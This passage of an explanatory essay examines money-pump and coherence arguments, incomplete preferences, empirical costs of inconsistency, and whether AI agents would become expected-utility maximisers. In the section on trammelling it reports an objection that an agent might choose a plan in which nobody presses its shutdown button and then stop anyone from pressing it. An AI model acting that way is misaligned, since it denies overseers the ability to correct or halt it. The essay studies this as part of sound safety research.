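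One objection is that it's odd to let past offers matter. Two women with the same tastes might own the same album, yet one would trade it for the egg and the other would refuse because she had once turned down the egg plus a dollar. Gustafsson's principle that only the remaining options matter rules out this difference. If rationality requires following that principle, Thornley's agent is irrational. But it is much less clear why we should expect an artificial agent to follow it.

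Such an agent would be easy to program. It could score each option on market value and sentimental value, and prefer one option to another only if the first scored at least as high on both and higher on one. The egg might score 100 and 0, the egg with a dollar 101 and 0, and the album 1 and 50. The agent could keep a list of everything it had turned down and refuse any option that was worse, by the same rule, than something on the list. It would have a stable gap between the album and the egg, and the trader could never use the two swaps to take its dollar.

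### When chance comes between the offers

The policy needs a restriction when chance is involved. Suppose the woman gives up the egg and the dollar for a ticket that depends on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, she wins the egg and $100. If it lands tails, she chooses between the egg alone and a postcard, both of which are worse than what she gave up. The policy then rules out both, although she clearly ought to take the egg.

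The natural remedy is to apply the policy only if no uncertainty has been resolved since she turned down the better option. This allows her to take the egg. She ends up with less than she started with, but so would an expected-utility maximiser who bought the same ticket and lost. The loss doesn't make her exploitable, because she wasn't bound to lose.

A trader could exploit the restriction by offering her the album for the egg and the dollar, tossing an unrelated coin, and then offering her the egg for the album. The toss resolves some uncertainty, so the restricted policy no longer applies, and she might lose her dollar however the coin lands. She can avoid this by choosing between whole plans at the start and sticking to her choice. She can then reject the plan "take the album, then take the egg whether the coin lands heads or tails", which always leaves her a dollar worse off than keeping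 what she has.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which Petersen wrote in the summer of 2023, develops this idea into a set of theorems. John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that preferential gaps lead agents to pursue dominated strategies, and Petersen set out to show that gaps don't have to have this effect.

Petersen distinguishes two levels of protection. At the weaker level, an agent's preferences never force it into a sure loss. When no outcome depends on chance, an agent has this protection even if it decides on each offer without foresight, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The woman with the album meets this condition, but the coffee drinker doesn't. At the stronger level, which Petersen calls opportunism, the agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

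The stronger protection is harder to achieve. If the woman refused every swap between things she couldn't rank, she would never lose her dollar. But suppose a stranger offered her the album for her egg and dollar, and then offered to take the album back for the egg and two dollars. She would refuse the first swap and miss a free dollar.

Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality to get the stronger protection. The agent considers the plans that its preferences now allow and picks any that wasn't worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. As with Thornley's policy, the agent only uses the rule to choose between options that its preferences already permit.

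Petersen checks the rule against three standard accounts of how agents plan:

- A naive agent picks the plan it likes best and looks again at each new choice. The rule protects it when it knows what is coming. The rule also protects it under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- A sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the last choice, as the coffee drinker did. The rule protects it under uncertainty even without that condition, so the result covers puzzles in which someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction.
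- A resolute agent picks a plan and carries it out even if it would later prefer to do something else. This is the easiest case, because the agent never carries out a plan that was worse than another from the start.

Petersen proves that a sophisticated agent with gaps can reason backward and still fail to be opportunistic if it uses an ordinary rule that ignores how its options compared earlier.

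### Offers the agent doesn't see coming

Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows in advance what trades it will be offered. He defends the assumption by saying that if an agent without this knowledge pursues a dominated strategy, the fault may lie in its ignorance rather than its preferences. This is a good reply to the claim that incomplete preferences are irrational. It is less helpful for predicting what will happen to artificial agents, because few of them will know every offer in advance, and losses caused by ignorance still leave them worse off.

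For simple swaps, though, the agent doesn't need to know what is coming. Suppose it can always keep what it has, and what it has is no worse than anything it has turned down. This remains true if it declines an offer that it doesn't prefer. It also remains true if it accepts an offer that the policy allows, because the policy rules out anything worse than what the agent is giving up or has turned down before. The policy never rules out an offer that the agent prefers to what it has. To be ruled out, that offer would have to be worse than something the agent had turned down, but then what it has would be worse than that thing too, which contradicts the assumption. So an agent with transitive preferences and a perfect memory can trade one offer at a time, without knowing what comes next, and never end up with something worse than it could have kept.

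Ignorance matters more when a choice closes off other options. Petersen describes an agent that can go up to get A or down to get B, and has no preference between them. It doesn't know that going down would also let it choose A+, an improved version of A. If it goes up, it will find out too late that it could have done better. Complete preferences don't prevent this mistake, because an agent that has them could be indifferent between A and B and also go up.

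Losses can arise in a similar way. Suppose the woman gives the egg and the dollar to an auctioneer in return for any lot in tomorrow's sale, expecting to take the album. The next day the album is gone, and she has to choose between the egg alone and a postcard. She can no longer keep both the egg and the dollar, so the policy can't prevent the loss. Someone with complete preferences who slightly preferred the album could have made the same deal and suffered the same loss.

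Incomplete preferences can also lose an agent money when its memory is poor. Suppose the woman tosses a coin whenever she lacks a preference, and forgets one in ten of the things she has turned down. She completes the trader's series if she accepts the first swap, forgets what she gave up, and then accepts the second. The chance of all three is 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1/40. Over a million decisions, she loses an average of $2.50 if she meets the series once in every 10,000 decisions, and $25,000 if she meets it at every decision. An expected-utility maximiser with no memory of past offers would lose nothing in either case, because it would never accept a series of swaps that led from A to A−.

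An agent with gaps is still exploitable if it can't remember or recognise what it has turned down. A trader might wait until the agent forgets, or hide the egg in a bundle so that the agent doesn't recognise it. How much the agent loses depends on how often it meets such traders, how long they are prepared to wait, and how well they disguise their offers. Thornley's argument establishes that a gap needn't make an agent exploitable, but not that every agent with gaps will follow the policy well enough to be safe.

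### Whether the policy fills in the gaps

Another objection is that the policy may prevent exploitation by leading the woman to behave as if her preferences were complete, which is what the coherence argument predicted. The policy uses her past refusals to settle present choices. After she gives up the egg and a dollar for the album, she will refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. After enough refusals, she might have a settled answer for almost every pair of options.

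Petersen calls this the "trammelling concern" and first replies with the example of a mule. The mule is hungry and thirsty, can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and stands five metres from each. Once it starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have set off for the water, so its walk doesn't reveal a preference for hay. In the same way, an agent that chooses a plan arbitrarily and then sticks to it hasn't acquired new preferences. Petersen describes this part of the case as conceptual, with no formal proof.

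The mule's case assumes that the agent knew its options from the start. Petersen gives separate results for agents that discover later choices only when they reach them. If the later choices lead to no new outcomes, the agent can still choose freely among the outcomes it was originally willing to accept. If new outcomes appear, its past refusals can restrict its choices, but only to a limited extent. Petersen sorts outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes. The agent can then always choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

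Suppose the woman might be offered either the egg or the album, along with zero, one, two or three dollars. If three dollars is never enough to settle the choice between the egg and the album, these eight outcomes fall into two classes. The theorem guarantees that she can always choose freely between the egg with three dollars and the album with three dollars, but it does not guarantee this for the other six outcomes. Her preferences will therefore never become fully complete, but she could still lose the freedom to choose between two outcomes where that freedom matters to someone.

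The classes also depend on an assumption that fails for many realistic gaps. The woman might be unable to choose between the egg and the album, but gladly give up the album for the egg plus a million dollars. She can then compare the egg plus a million dollars with either the egg alone or the album, but she can't compare the egg alone with the album. These three outcomes can't be sorted into Petersen's classes, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. Petersen also leaves out cases that combine unforeseen choices with chance events.

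A reply posted under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects to the argument about the mule. On this view, an agent that picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences has done all its trammelling at once. The choices it was originally permitted to make don't matter, because people have to deal with what it does.

This matters because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to create agents that let people shut them down. He explains that earlier researchers with this goal considered only agents with complete preferences, which will often care whether someone presses the shutdown button. He thinks that training agents to have gaps in their preferences could help. According to the reply, an agent with gaps might still arbitrarily choose a plan in which nobody presses the button and then stop anyone from pressing it. Gaps alone wouldn't prevent this, but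 Thornley's proposal includes further conditions meant to do so.

The objection has more force against a single agent than against its kind. If we offered a thousand fresh copies of the woman's program a choice between the egg and the album, with a coin toss to break ties, about half would take each. If we then added a dollar to the egg and asked a thousand more fresh copies, about half would still take the album. A thousand indifferent expected-utility maximisers would all take the egg and the dollar. An observer could therefore measure the gap's effect, even if each copy becomes predictable once it has chosen. Within one long run, however, the agent may look more and more like a maximiser, and someone who has to live with that agent may reasonably care more about this.

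Another reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences needs only one tie-breaking rule to make them complete, and that the agent with the extra rule would often be simpler and just as capable. This may be a good reason to expect complete preferences, but it is an argument about which agents are easiest to build and does not depend on money pumps.

### What clever traders would select for

One can also treat each money pump as a small selection theorem, a result about which agents would do well in a particular environment. On this view, it matters little whether a general theorem covers every agent, because certain agents would still lose money wherever traders look for customers to exploit.

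Suppose a trader offers each of four agents the series of trades best suited to exploiting that agent. All four know the offers in advance and remember them.

| Agent | Average loss per series |
|---|---|
| Coffee drinker with circular preferences | 1 cent |
| Agent with a gap that tosses a coin at each swap | 25 cents |
| Agent with a gap that follows Thornley's policy | Nothing |
| Expected-utility maximiser | Nothing |

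The trader would eventually bankrupt the first two and make no money from the others. This environment would therefore select against circular preferences and against careless choices between things an agent can't rank, but it wouldn't favour the expected-utility maximiser over the agent that follows the policy. To separate those two, the environment would have to put agents at a disadvantage for something else, such as having a poor memory or using resources to keep a list of refused offers. Thornley acknowledges that artificial agents trained in the standard way may turn out to be expected-utility maximisers for reasons unrelated to coherence arguments. He also warns that agents which aren't expected-utility maximisers can still be dangerous.

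## Losses that occur without an exploiter

Circular preferences can be expensive even if nobody is trying to profit from them. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky borrows an example from Steve Omohundro about someone who prefers being in Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. She will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. If each ride costs $50, she will have spent $150 on three rides by the time she is back in San Francisco.

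The drivers earn their fares without exploiting her. None of them looked for a flaw in her preferences, and they would charge any other passenger the same. She also loses time, which nobody gains. When Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking why it is bad for one person to have a penny instead of another, he answers that the penny can stand for the time spent going in circles, which is gone for everyone.

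The taxi passenger can lose money more often than the coffee drinker, who has to wait for a trader, because taxis between the three cities run all day. The delivery program that picks its packing tape once a year never gets a chance to swap. An agent wastes money this way only if it can keep switching, the price is low enough that each switch seems worthwhile, and it doesn't notice the pattern. Most people would presumably notice after a round or two.

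### A hospital that pays different prices for a life

In Yudkowsky's other main example, which doesn't involve going in circles, a hospital administrator called Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on the hospital's other needs. The story comes from a psychology experiment published in 2000, in which most subjects got angry at Robert for even considering the question. But the hospital's other needs include equipment that saves lives. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100,000,000, supposes that he wants only to save as many lives as possible, and lists some of his options.

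| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Johnny's transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten wards that each asked for a dialysis machine. He has spent $1,000,000 to save one life and refused to spend about $33,000 per person to save thirty. If he had spent the $1,000,000 on dialysis instead, he would have saved 29 more people.

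The same calculation works for any two programmes. If saving a life costs c₁ in the first and c₂ in the second, moving a sum M from the first to the second changes the number of lives saved by M/c₂ − M/c₁, which is positive whenever c₁ is larger than c₂. Robert can keep saving more lives by moving money until the last dollars he spends in each programme save lives at the same cost. He then behaves as if he had put a single dollar value on a life, even if he would be horrified to name one.

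Yudkowsky notes that many prices might fit Robert's choices equally well. If Robert accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has none in between, any price in that range describes him. The rule is also only approximate when options are large. A programme that saves 100,000 lives for $200,000,000 costs only $2,000 a life, but Robert can't afford it.

He doesn't have to value every life equally either. Suppose he moves $100,000 from saving eight seventy-year-olds to saving two ten-year-olds, perhaps because he thinks one child matters more than four old people. Elsewhere in the budget, he twice gives up saving one child to save two seventy-year-olds. Overall, he has saved the same number of children and four fewer old people. Like Alice's fruit trades, this is a mistake whatever weights he puts on the two ages, as long as old people count for something.

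Nobody gains from Robert's failure to save more lives, so the example shows that inconsistent choices can do great harm without an exploiter. It is weaker evidence against unusual preferences, because Robert's preference for saving more lives is orderly and he just pursues it badly. A hospital could waste lives in the same way because two committees never compared their budgets. Robert also doesn't need complete preferences to avoid the waste. An administrator who couldn't rank one child against three old people could still draw up the whole budget at once and reject any plan that saved fewer people in one age group and no more in the other.

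Some waste may also take more effort to find than it is worth. Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems, because there are too many possibilities to consider. A hospital might spend more on comparing its smallest programmes than it could gain by rearranging them.

### When going in a circle is a loss

The taxi passenger's circular trip is a loss only if she cares about which city she is in and not about the travel itself. Someone who takes a sightseeing tour also ends up where she started with less money, but she hasn't wasted anything if she enjoyed the ride. Similarly, paying to swap through three pizza toppings is a loss only if the diner cares about toppings and money, and not about the sequence of swaps.

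In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo develops an objection from Rohin Shah, who had argued that any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every complete history of the universe in which the agent does exactly what it did, and 0 to every other history. By this measure, the taxi passenger who paid $150 to go round in a circle achieved the highest possible utility.

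We can't use such a function to predict what she will do, because we can't write it down until she has done it. This is a problem for the coherence argument, which is supposed to predict how advanced agents will behave. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, then the claim that advanced agents will maximise one doesn't rule out any behaviour.

One response is to require the utility function to score the state of the world at each moment instead of whole histories. San Francisco would then have a fixed value, and paying to leave it and come back would make no sense for someone who could have stayed. Ngo objects that no coherence theorem imposes this requirement. No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time either, although he accepts that a very intelligent AI system probably would.

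The requirement would also exclude goals that seem sensible. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. In the final year, the world may contain no trace of whether anyone read it in year 500, so its state then doesn't settle whether she succeeded. Shah gives the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied if he played only the last note and falsely believed he had played the rest. People who follow act-based constraints also care about how an outcome came about.

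Even scoring momentary states might not make the taxi passenger inconsistent. She returns to San Francisco slightly older and with memories of the trip, so she is not in quite the same state as when she left. Ngo compares her to someone who refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later. We would normally call this inconsistent, although the person now remembers refusing the first offer. We ignore that difference because it seems trivial to us, but none of the axioms requires an agent to ignore it.

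Gustafsson's objection to unlimited redescription is good when we judge whether someone is rational, but it gives us no reason to expect an artificial agent to care only about the differences that matter to us.

Ngo concludes that the prediction has content only if we sort outcomes by features that humans consider important. He would prefer to replace formal coherence as a predictor with Shah's looser notion of "goal-directedness". He later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions, one based on momentary states and one on whole histories, were useful, but that he still stood by the broad thrust of the post.

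A good reply to Shah and Ngo is that we often know enough about what an agent wants to recognise a loss. The hospital example works because Yudkowsky stipulates that Robert cares about lives and not at all about money. An auditor could then count the lives saved and show that Robert could have saved more, even if someone invented a utility function to excuse his choices. Money, energy and time are also useful for so many purposes that most agents will have some reason not to waste them.

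This restores the content of the theorems by adding an assumption about what the agent values, which coherence alone doesn't supply. If Robert also believes that a hospital must never abandon a child on its waiting list, then he gave up the 29 lives for something he wanted. The dialysis patients could still object to that tradeoff, but they would be disputing his values, not his consistency.

The taxi passenger's other choices can help us work out which description is right. If she likes riding in taxis, she should be just as happy to pay for a round trip through three other towns. If she only has circular preferences among these three cities, she would have no reason to pay for that trip.

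Yudkowsky considers a similar excuse in his discussion of the Allais paradox. In his version, most people prefer a certain $1,000,000 to a 90 per cent chance of $5,000,000, but most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5,000,000 to a 50 per cent chance of $1,000,000. No expected-utility maximiser has both preferences, because the second pair of gambles is the first with every chance of winning halved.

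Someone with both preferences might say that she values the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky grants that such feelings are worth something, but doubts that a minute of feeling certain is worth giving up the chance of another $4,000,000. He suggests asking whether that extra money would improve her life by at least a ninth as much as the first million. If it would, she should take the gamble on $5,000,000 both times. Taking the certain million then loses her expected value by her own standards, even with no trader exploiting her, unless she values the feeling of certainty enough to make up the difference.

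Choices can also look inconsistent when the agent has a good reason for them. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, adapt an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Mr Polite won't take the last apple from a basket at a dinner party, but he would take an apple if there were two. The second apple reverses his choice between taking one and taking nothing, yet he is only following a rule of good manners.

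Houston, McNamara and Steer modelled an animal trying to survive the winter by choosing between feeding places that differ in how much food they offer and how likely a predator is to kill it there. At some levels of stored energy, the animal has the best chance of survival if it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. An animal that followed a consistent ranking would be more likely to die.

### What inconsistency costs people

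Losses are easier to identify for people, since most want to be richer and healthier. Arkes and colleagues, who are psychologists, searched the research literature for evidence that being inconsistent leaves people worse off.

| Type of inconsistency | Publications found | Evidence of a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circular preferences | 107 | None showed a person being continually exploited |
| Choosing one gamble but putting a higher price on the other | 1,036 | Four tested whether people paid a cost |
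| Choosing differently when the same options are described differently | 11 | None |
| Reversing a choice between two options when a third is added | 200 | None |

In the four studies that tested whether inconsistent preferences led to losses, experimenters traded against the inconsistent subjects, who mostly learned to avoid the losses. The psychologists also checked several hundred other articles on preferences that change with how the options are described. They found only some negotiation experiments with indirect signs of harm, such as an effect on business students' grades.

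In October 2011, they also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for cases in which inconsistency had made people less rich, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. The researchers proposed ten studies, and only one seemed to deserve a closer look. In that study, people divided hypothetical bets in a way that broke the rule of probability that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all.

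Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of losses is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the losses too obvious to test, or may have looked for them, found nothing and struggled to publish the result. The search on circular preferences covered only people who were continually exploited, so someone who wasted one afternoon in taxis would not have counted. The mailing-list question was broad enough to include her, but the answers depended on what busy researchers could remember.

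Some evidence even suggests that inconsistent people can do better. Arkes and colleagues report an experiment by Berg, Eckel and Johnson with more than 800 participants and 72 problems. People who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average than people who didn't, even after adjusting for attitudes to risk, household income and success in school.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied beliefs about a screening test for prostate cancer. They asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, for estimates such as how common the disease is and how often the test is right. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another under the laws of probability, and whether they matched the scientific evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate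 beliefs. Berg and his colleagues found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss. The result shows that people's beliefs can be consistent but wrong, though it comes from a small and unusual group answering questions about a single test. Because the study concerns beliefs, it also provides little evidence about losses from circular preferences.

A larger study found that consistent people were richer. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 adults in the Netherlands 25 budgets to divide, one at a time, between two accounts in which points cost different amounts. At the end, a computer picked one round and one account at random, and the participant received €0.25 for each point in that account.

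The economists then looked for choices that contradicted each other. Someone who picks division A of the points when she could have afforded division B contradicts herself if she also picks B when A would cost her less. Each person's score depended on how far her budgets would have to shrink to remove all such contradictions. The average score was 0.881 out of 1, which means budgets would have had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average.

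They compared these scores with household wealth, using the score of whoever managed the household's finances. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18 per cent more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. For a household with roughly average wealth (€164,130), this would be about €30,000. The estimate changed little when they also adjusted for attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live. In the version Choi and colleagues published in 2014, the difference is 15 to 19 per cent.

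This is a large difference, but a correlation can't show that inconsistency made anyone poorer. Wealth might give people the education or peace of mind to do well on the task, or something else might cause both. Choi and colleagues treat the score as a sign of a general ability to make decisions, which also affects how much wealth people accumulate. If they are right, the less consistent households may be poorer because they make worse decisions of many kinds, rather than because their inconsistencies cost them money directly. Training them to give consistent answers in the experiment might leave them no richer.

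A participant in the study who put every point into the same account every time would get a perfect consistency score, even though she would often be buying the more expensive points for the same chance of a payout. Some inconsistent choices could come from miscalculations or slips rather than circular preferences. Choi and colleagues also found that people with higher scores were more likely to own their homes, and Dutch tax law strongly favoured home ownership. That tax advantage could make a household richer even if nobody in it had ever paid to trade in a circle.

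Supermarket records allow a more direct estimate of what inconsistency could cost. Suppose a shopper chooses between basket X, with two apples and four oranges, and basket Y, with four apples and two oranges. Apples cost $1 and oranges $2 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second.

| | Price of X | Price of Y | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | $10 | $8 | X |
| Second week | $8 | $10 | Y |

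She spent $20 but could have bought the same two baskets for $16 in the opposite order. If her tastes were the same in both weeks, then in at least one of them she paid $2 extra for a basket she liked no better than the cheaper one. If she preferred oranges one week and apples the next, she wasted nothing. A trader who knew her habits and had fruit in stock could have sold her each basket for $10, restocked when it cost $8, and kept the $4 difference.

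In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) calculated how much money a trader could have extracted from households by exploiting inconsistencies in their food purchases. They found many inconsistencies, but most were worth little. Once they allowed for errors in the data, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. In a 2010 version of the paper, they concluded that most households were not fully rational but were close to it.

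These amounts measure how exposed the shoppers were, not how much they lost, since no trader was there to take the money. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) defends the amount that can be pumped from a consumer as a useful measure of how far she departs from maximising a utility function. Estimating her expected loss would also require knowing how often she meets someone able to extract that amount. Such a trader would have to predict her purchases, whereas the economists had complete records of them. Even with those records, calculating the average or median amount is impractical for datasets as large as this one, as Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed in a comment on the economists' paper.

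The amounts may also be small partly because prices were steady. Choi and colleagues point out that inconsistency can go undetected in shopping data if prices vary little or each person makes few choices. If oranges had cost $1.10 and apples $1 in the first week, and the prices had been reversed in the second, the trader could have made only 40 cents instead of $4 from the shopper who bought the same two baskets, although her choices would have been just as inconsistent.

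## Whether agents or their makers would remove the vulnerability

A household that learned how much a trader could extract from its shopping might start to shop more consistently, or it might decide that the savings weren't worth the trouble. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that arguments about coherence are "not going to fly in from the platonic realm and reshape irrational creatures". She sees three main ways they could affect real agents. An agent might have a reason to reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it might have a reason to make it more consistent, or consistent agents might have an advantage in competition. The first two could happen even to an agent that has no competitors.

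### What an agent would gain by repairing itself

Grace imagines a program called Assistant-Bot that shops for its owner. It buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week instead of $5, an extra $52 a year, and can't use the morning classes.

An observer could still say that Assistant-Bot wanted this series of purchases, since any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace answers that we have to look at how the program works internally. Suppose it wants its owner to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but gives these wants different strengths in different comparisons. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other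 unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect the second couple to drive off once they agree.

Shah replied that he had meant only to deny that intelligence alone shows that a system cares about anything. He accepts that a system with weak goals might come to pursue them more consistently. Neither he nor Grace claims to know how strong this effect is. Grace says the effect occurs only if the agent or its maker can notice the inconsistency, cares about it and can make changes. She adds that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox.

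An agent that can repair itself has to decide whether the repair is worth the effort. The coffee drinker who rarely met her three offers lost only 0.000075 cents per decision. If fixing her preferences took $10 worth of thought, she would need more than 13 million decisions to recover that amount. If an exploiter made her the offers at every decision, she would need about 1,333 decisions. Neither figure includes the value of the preference she would have to give up.

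She could also protect herself more easily by refusing to pay for any cup she has already traded away. Her preferences would still be circular, but this particular money pump would no longer work. One commenter on Grace's post points out that easy fixes like this reduce the pressure to become consistent in general.

Grace is also unsure whether an inconsistent agent should want to reform by its own standards. Suppose an agent is always willing to trade an apple for $1 or for $2, in either direction. It can buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, and be content with each trade. Being a dollar poorer seems bad to the agent, but it also considers both trades perfectly fair. Grace asks why the agent should correct its preferences because of the first judgement and ignore the second. By choosing the right chain of trades, the agent could justify becoming less consistent just as easily.

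Perhaps the direct comparison between more money and less should outweigh a chain of trades. Most people would probably agree, and Grace's impression is that people become more consistent over time. But an artificial agent might resolve such conflicts differently than people do.

It is also unclear what it would mean for a real agent to become an expected-utility maximiser. Another reply to Grace compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when the points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, and they have some connection to real health, but a surgeon trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible wouldn't know where to begin. Similarly, we don't know which parts of a real agent are its preferences, except by looking at what it does. Someone else answered that health points would be a great discovery if they helped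 doctors decide whom to treat first, even if nobody could define them exactly. This seems fair, but a rough measure for comparing agents still isn't enough to predict what a particular agent would change about itself.

### Consistency that doesn't come from losses

An agent might become more consistent even if it never loses anything. The forum post *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians, for example, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare and explain many of their other intuitions in terms of it. They gain a theory that gives clear answers in difficult cases, but must accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant. The post describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and "conservatism", which means keeping one's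 existing values.

Something similar might happen in neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems. Training changes the numbers inside a network gradually, which tends to preserve its existing values, but it also tends to find simple solutions. A network that has stopped improving on its training examples sometimes suddenly becomes good at new ones after much more training. The usual explanation is that it has found a simpler rule that covers both.

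Simplicity may not get rid of circular preferences, however. A ranking is often simpler than a list of separate preferences. Ranking 100 options takes 100 scores, while listing the preference between each pair takes 4,950 entries. But a short rule can also produce a cycle. The coffee drinker's rule is to take less sugar unless the difference is two lumps, and then to take more. A network biased toward simple descriptions of her tastes might well learn this rule and keep the cycle.

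A commenter also asks why an agent that values several things would rewrite itself to value a summary of them instead, when it could use the summary to make quick decisions and still care about the original values. The post's author replies that it is often unclear what to do when the original values conflict, and that a capable mind would probably try to correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense. This is plausible for someone who has to choose between honesty and kindness every day, but less so for the coffee drinker, whose rule already settles the choice between any two cups. The post notes that people rarely feel an urge to systematise their tastes in food. It also suggests that AI systems may need simplicity less than people do, because human brains have less room and less data to work with, and it describes the whole idea as speculative.

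### What training can correct

AI makers can change a system that doesn't change itself. They usually train it by having it attempt many tasks and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A losing series of trades affects this process only if it comes up in training and lowers the score.

Suppose a company trains a shopping program on 100,000 decisions, and a series of trades that could lose it three cents comes up once in every 10,000. The program meets ten of these series, and if it completes a quarter of them, it loses about 7.5 cents. If it also buys the wrong size of shoe a thousand times, training will do much more to correct that mistake. The company could hire testers to offer the program losing trades constantly, which would raise the exposure rate in training to almost 1, but the testers would have to think of the right trades. The program might also learn to refuse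 losing trades on gym upgrades without learning to refuse them on phone contracts.

Whether the company fixes Assistant-Bot depends on who loses the money. Grace notes that makers and users who want to keep their money have much the same reason to fix Assistant-Bot as it has to fix itself. But a maker that earned a commission from the gym would have less reason to do so.

Makers may also want to change preferences that are consistent. In another of Grace's examples, an owner would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but her AI system buys her one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system's preferences are consistent, because it has always cared about Tuesdays. But its owner has paid at least $2 more than the ball is worth to her, so she has a reason to change the system. Makers therefore have an incentive to build systems that want what their owners want, which will make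 the systems only as consistent as their owners.

### A contract about pizza

Makers might also have a reason to fill in gaps in a system's preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* argues for this with an example in which two people who always share a pizza each score the toppings.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
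| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Two people start with one pizza, and a few times an evening someone offers them another, chosen at random. They swap only if both prefer the new one. The pair therefore acts like a single agent with a preferential gap. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but it won't trade either one for anchovy, or anchovy for either one.

Both would do better if they signed a contract before the evening began. John would sometimes let the pair trade mushroom for anchovy, and David would sometimes let it trade anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose that without the contract, 100 evenings would end with mushroom 30 times, anchovy 30 times and pepperoni 20 times. If each concession changes the result on ten evenings, the totals become 20 for mushroom, 30 for anchovy and 30 for pepperoni, and each of them gains ten points by his own scores. They can keep the number of anchovy evenings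 the same by using random numbers to decide when each concession applies.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with this kind of gap have an incentive to complete their preferences. They acknowledge that their set-up is odd because John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If John and David thought ahead while trading, they might accept mushroom in the hope of swapping it for sausage later. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the set-up may still be realistic if a designer chooses the system's preferences in advance, or if evolution or a training process shapes them.

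Thornley answered with a dilemma. If the pair can think ahead, it can plan to trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, because both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom. It doesn't need a general preference between mushroom and anchovy to do this. If the pair can't think ahead, it will turn down the anchovy and keep the mushroom, but it won't know that it could have had pepperoni, so it won't feel any pressure to change. The pressure has to come from someone else who can see the missed trade, and that person might have reasons to leave the pair without a preference between mushroom and anchovy.

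A designer can't always reduce the losses by filling the gap in the agent's preferences either. Suppose the agent has to choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would let it later get A+, a better version of A. The other half, choosing A would let it later get B+. If it chooses A with probability p, it misses the improvement with probability 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p), which is always 0.5, so making it always choose A or always choose B doesn't help. If A+ were the available improvement 60 per cent of the time, a designer could reduce the chance of a miss to 40 per cent by making the agent always choose B. To reduce it further, the designer would have to teach the agent to think ahead, and then the gap would no longer cause the losses.

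Wentworth replied that a real agent may think ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can estimate the probability of each offer and choose the plan it prefers given those estimates. If the agent misjudges the probabilities and never finds out, the mistake won't lead it to change its preferences.

The dilemma is less convincing when the agent does find out. A shopper who can't plan ahead can still read her bank statement, and John and David might learn the next morning that pepperoni had been available. That would give them a reason to change something, but they could start asking what else is on offer. It isn't clear why they would decide to rank mushroom against anchovy permanently.

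### Whether the benefits are worth the costs

The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a version of the coherence argument about artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI systems with roughly human cognitive abilities or better. The argument has three premises:

1. Any agent that breaks one of the four axioms of expected utility is exploitable.
2. Artificial general intelligence won't be exploitable.
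3. Knowing that it will behave like an expected-utility maximiser helps us predict what it will do.

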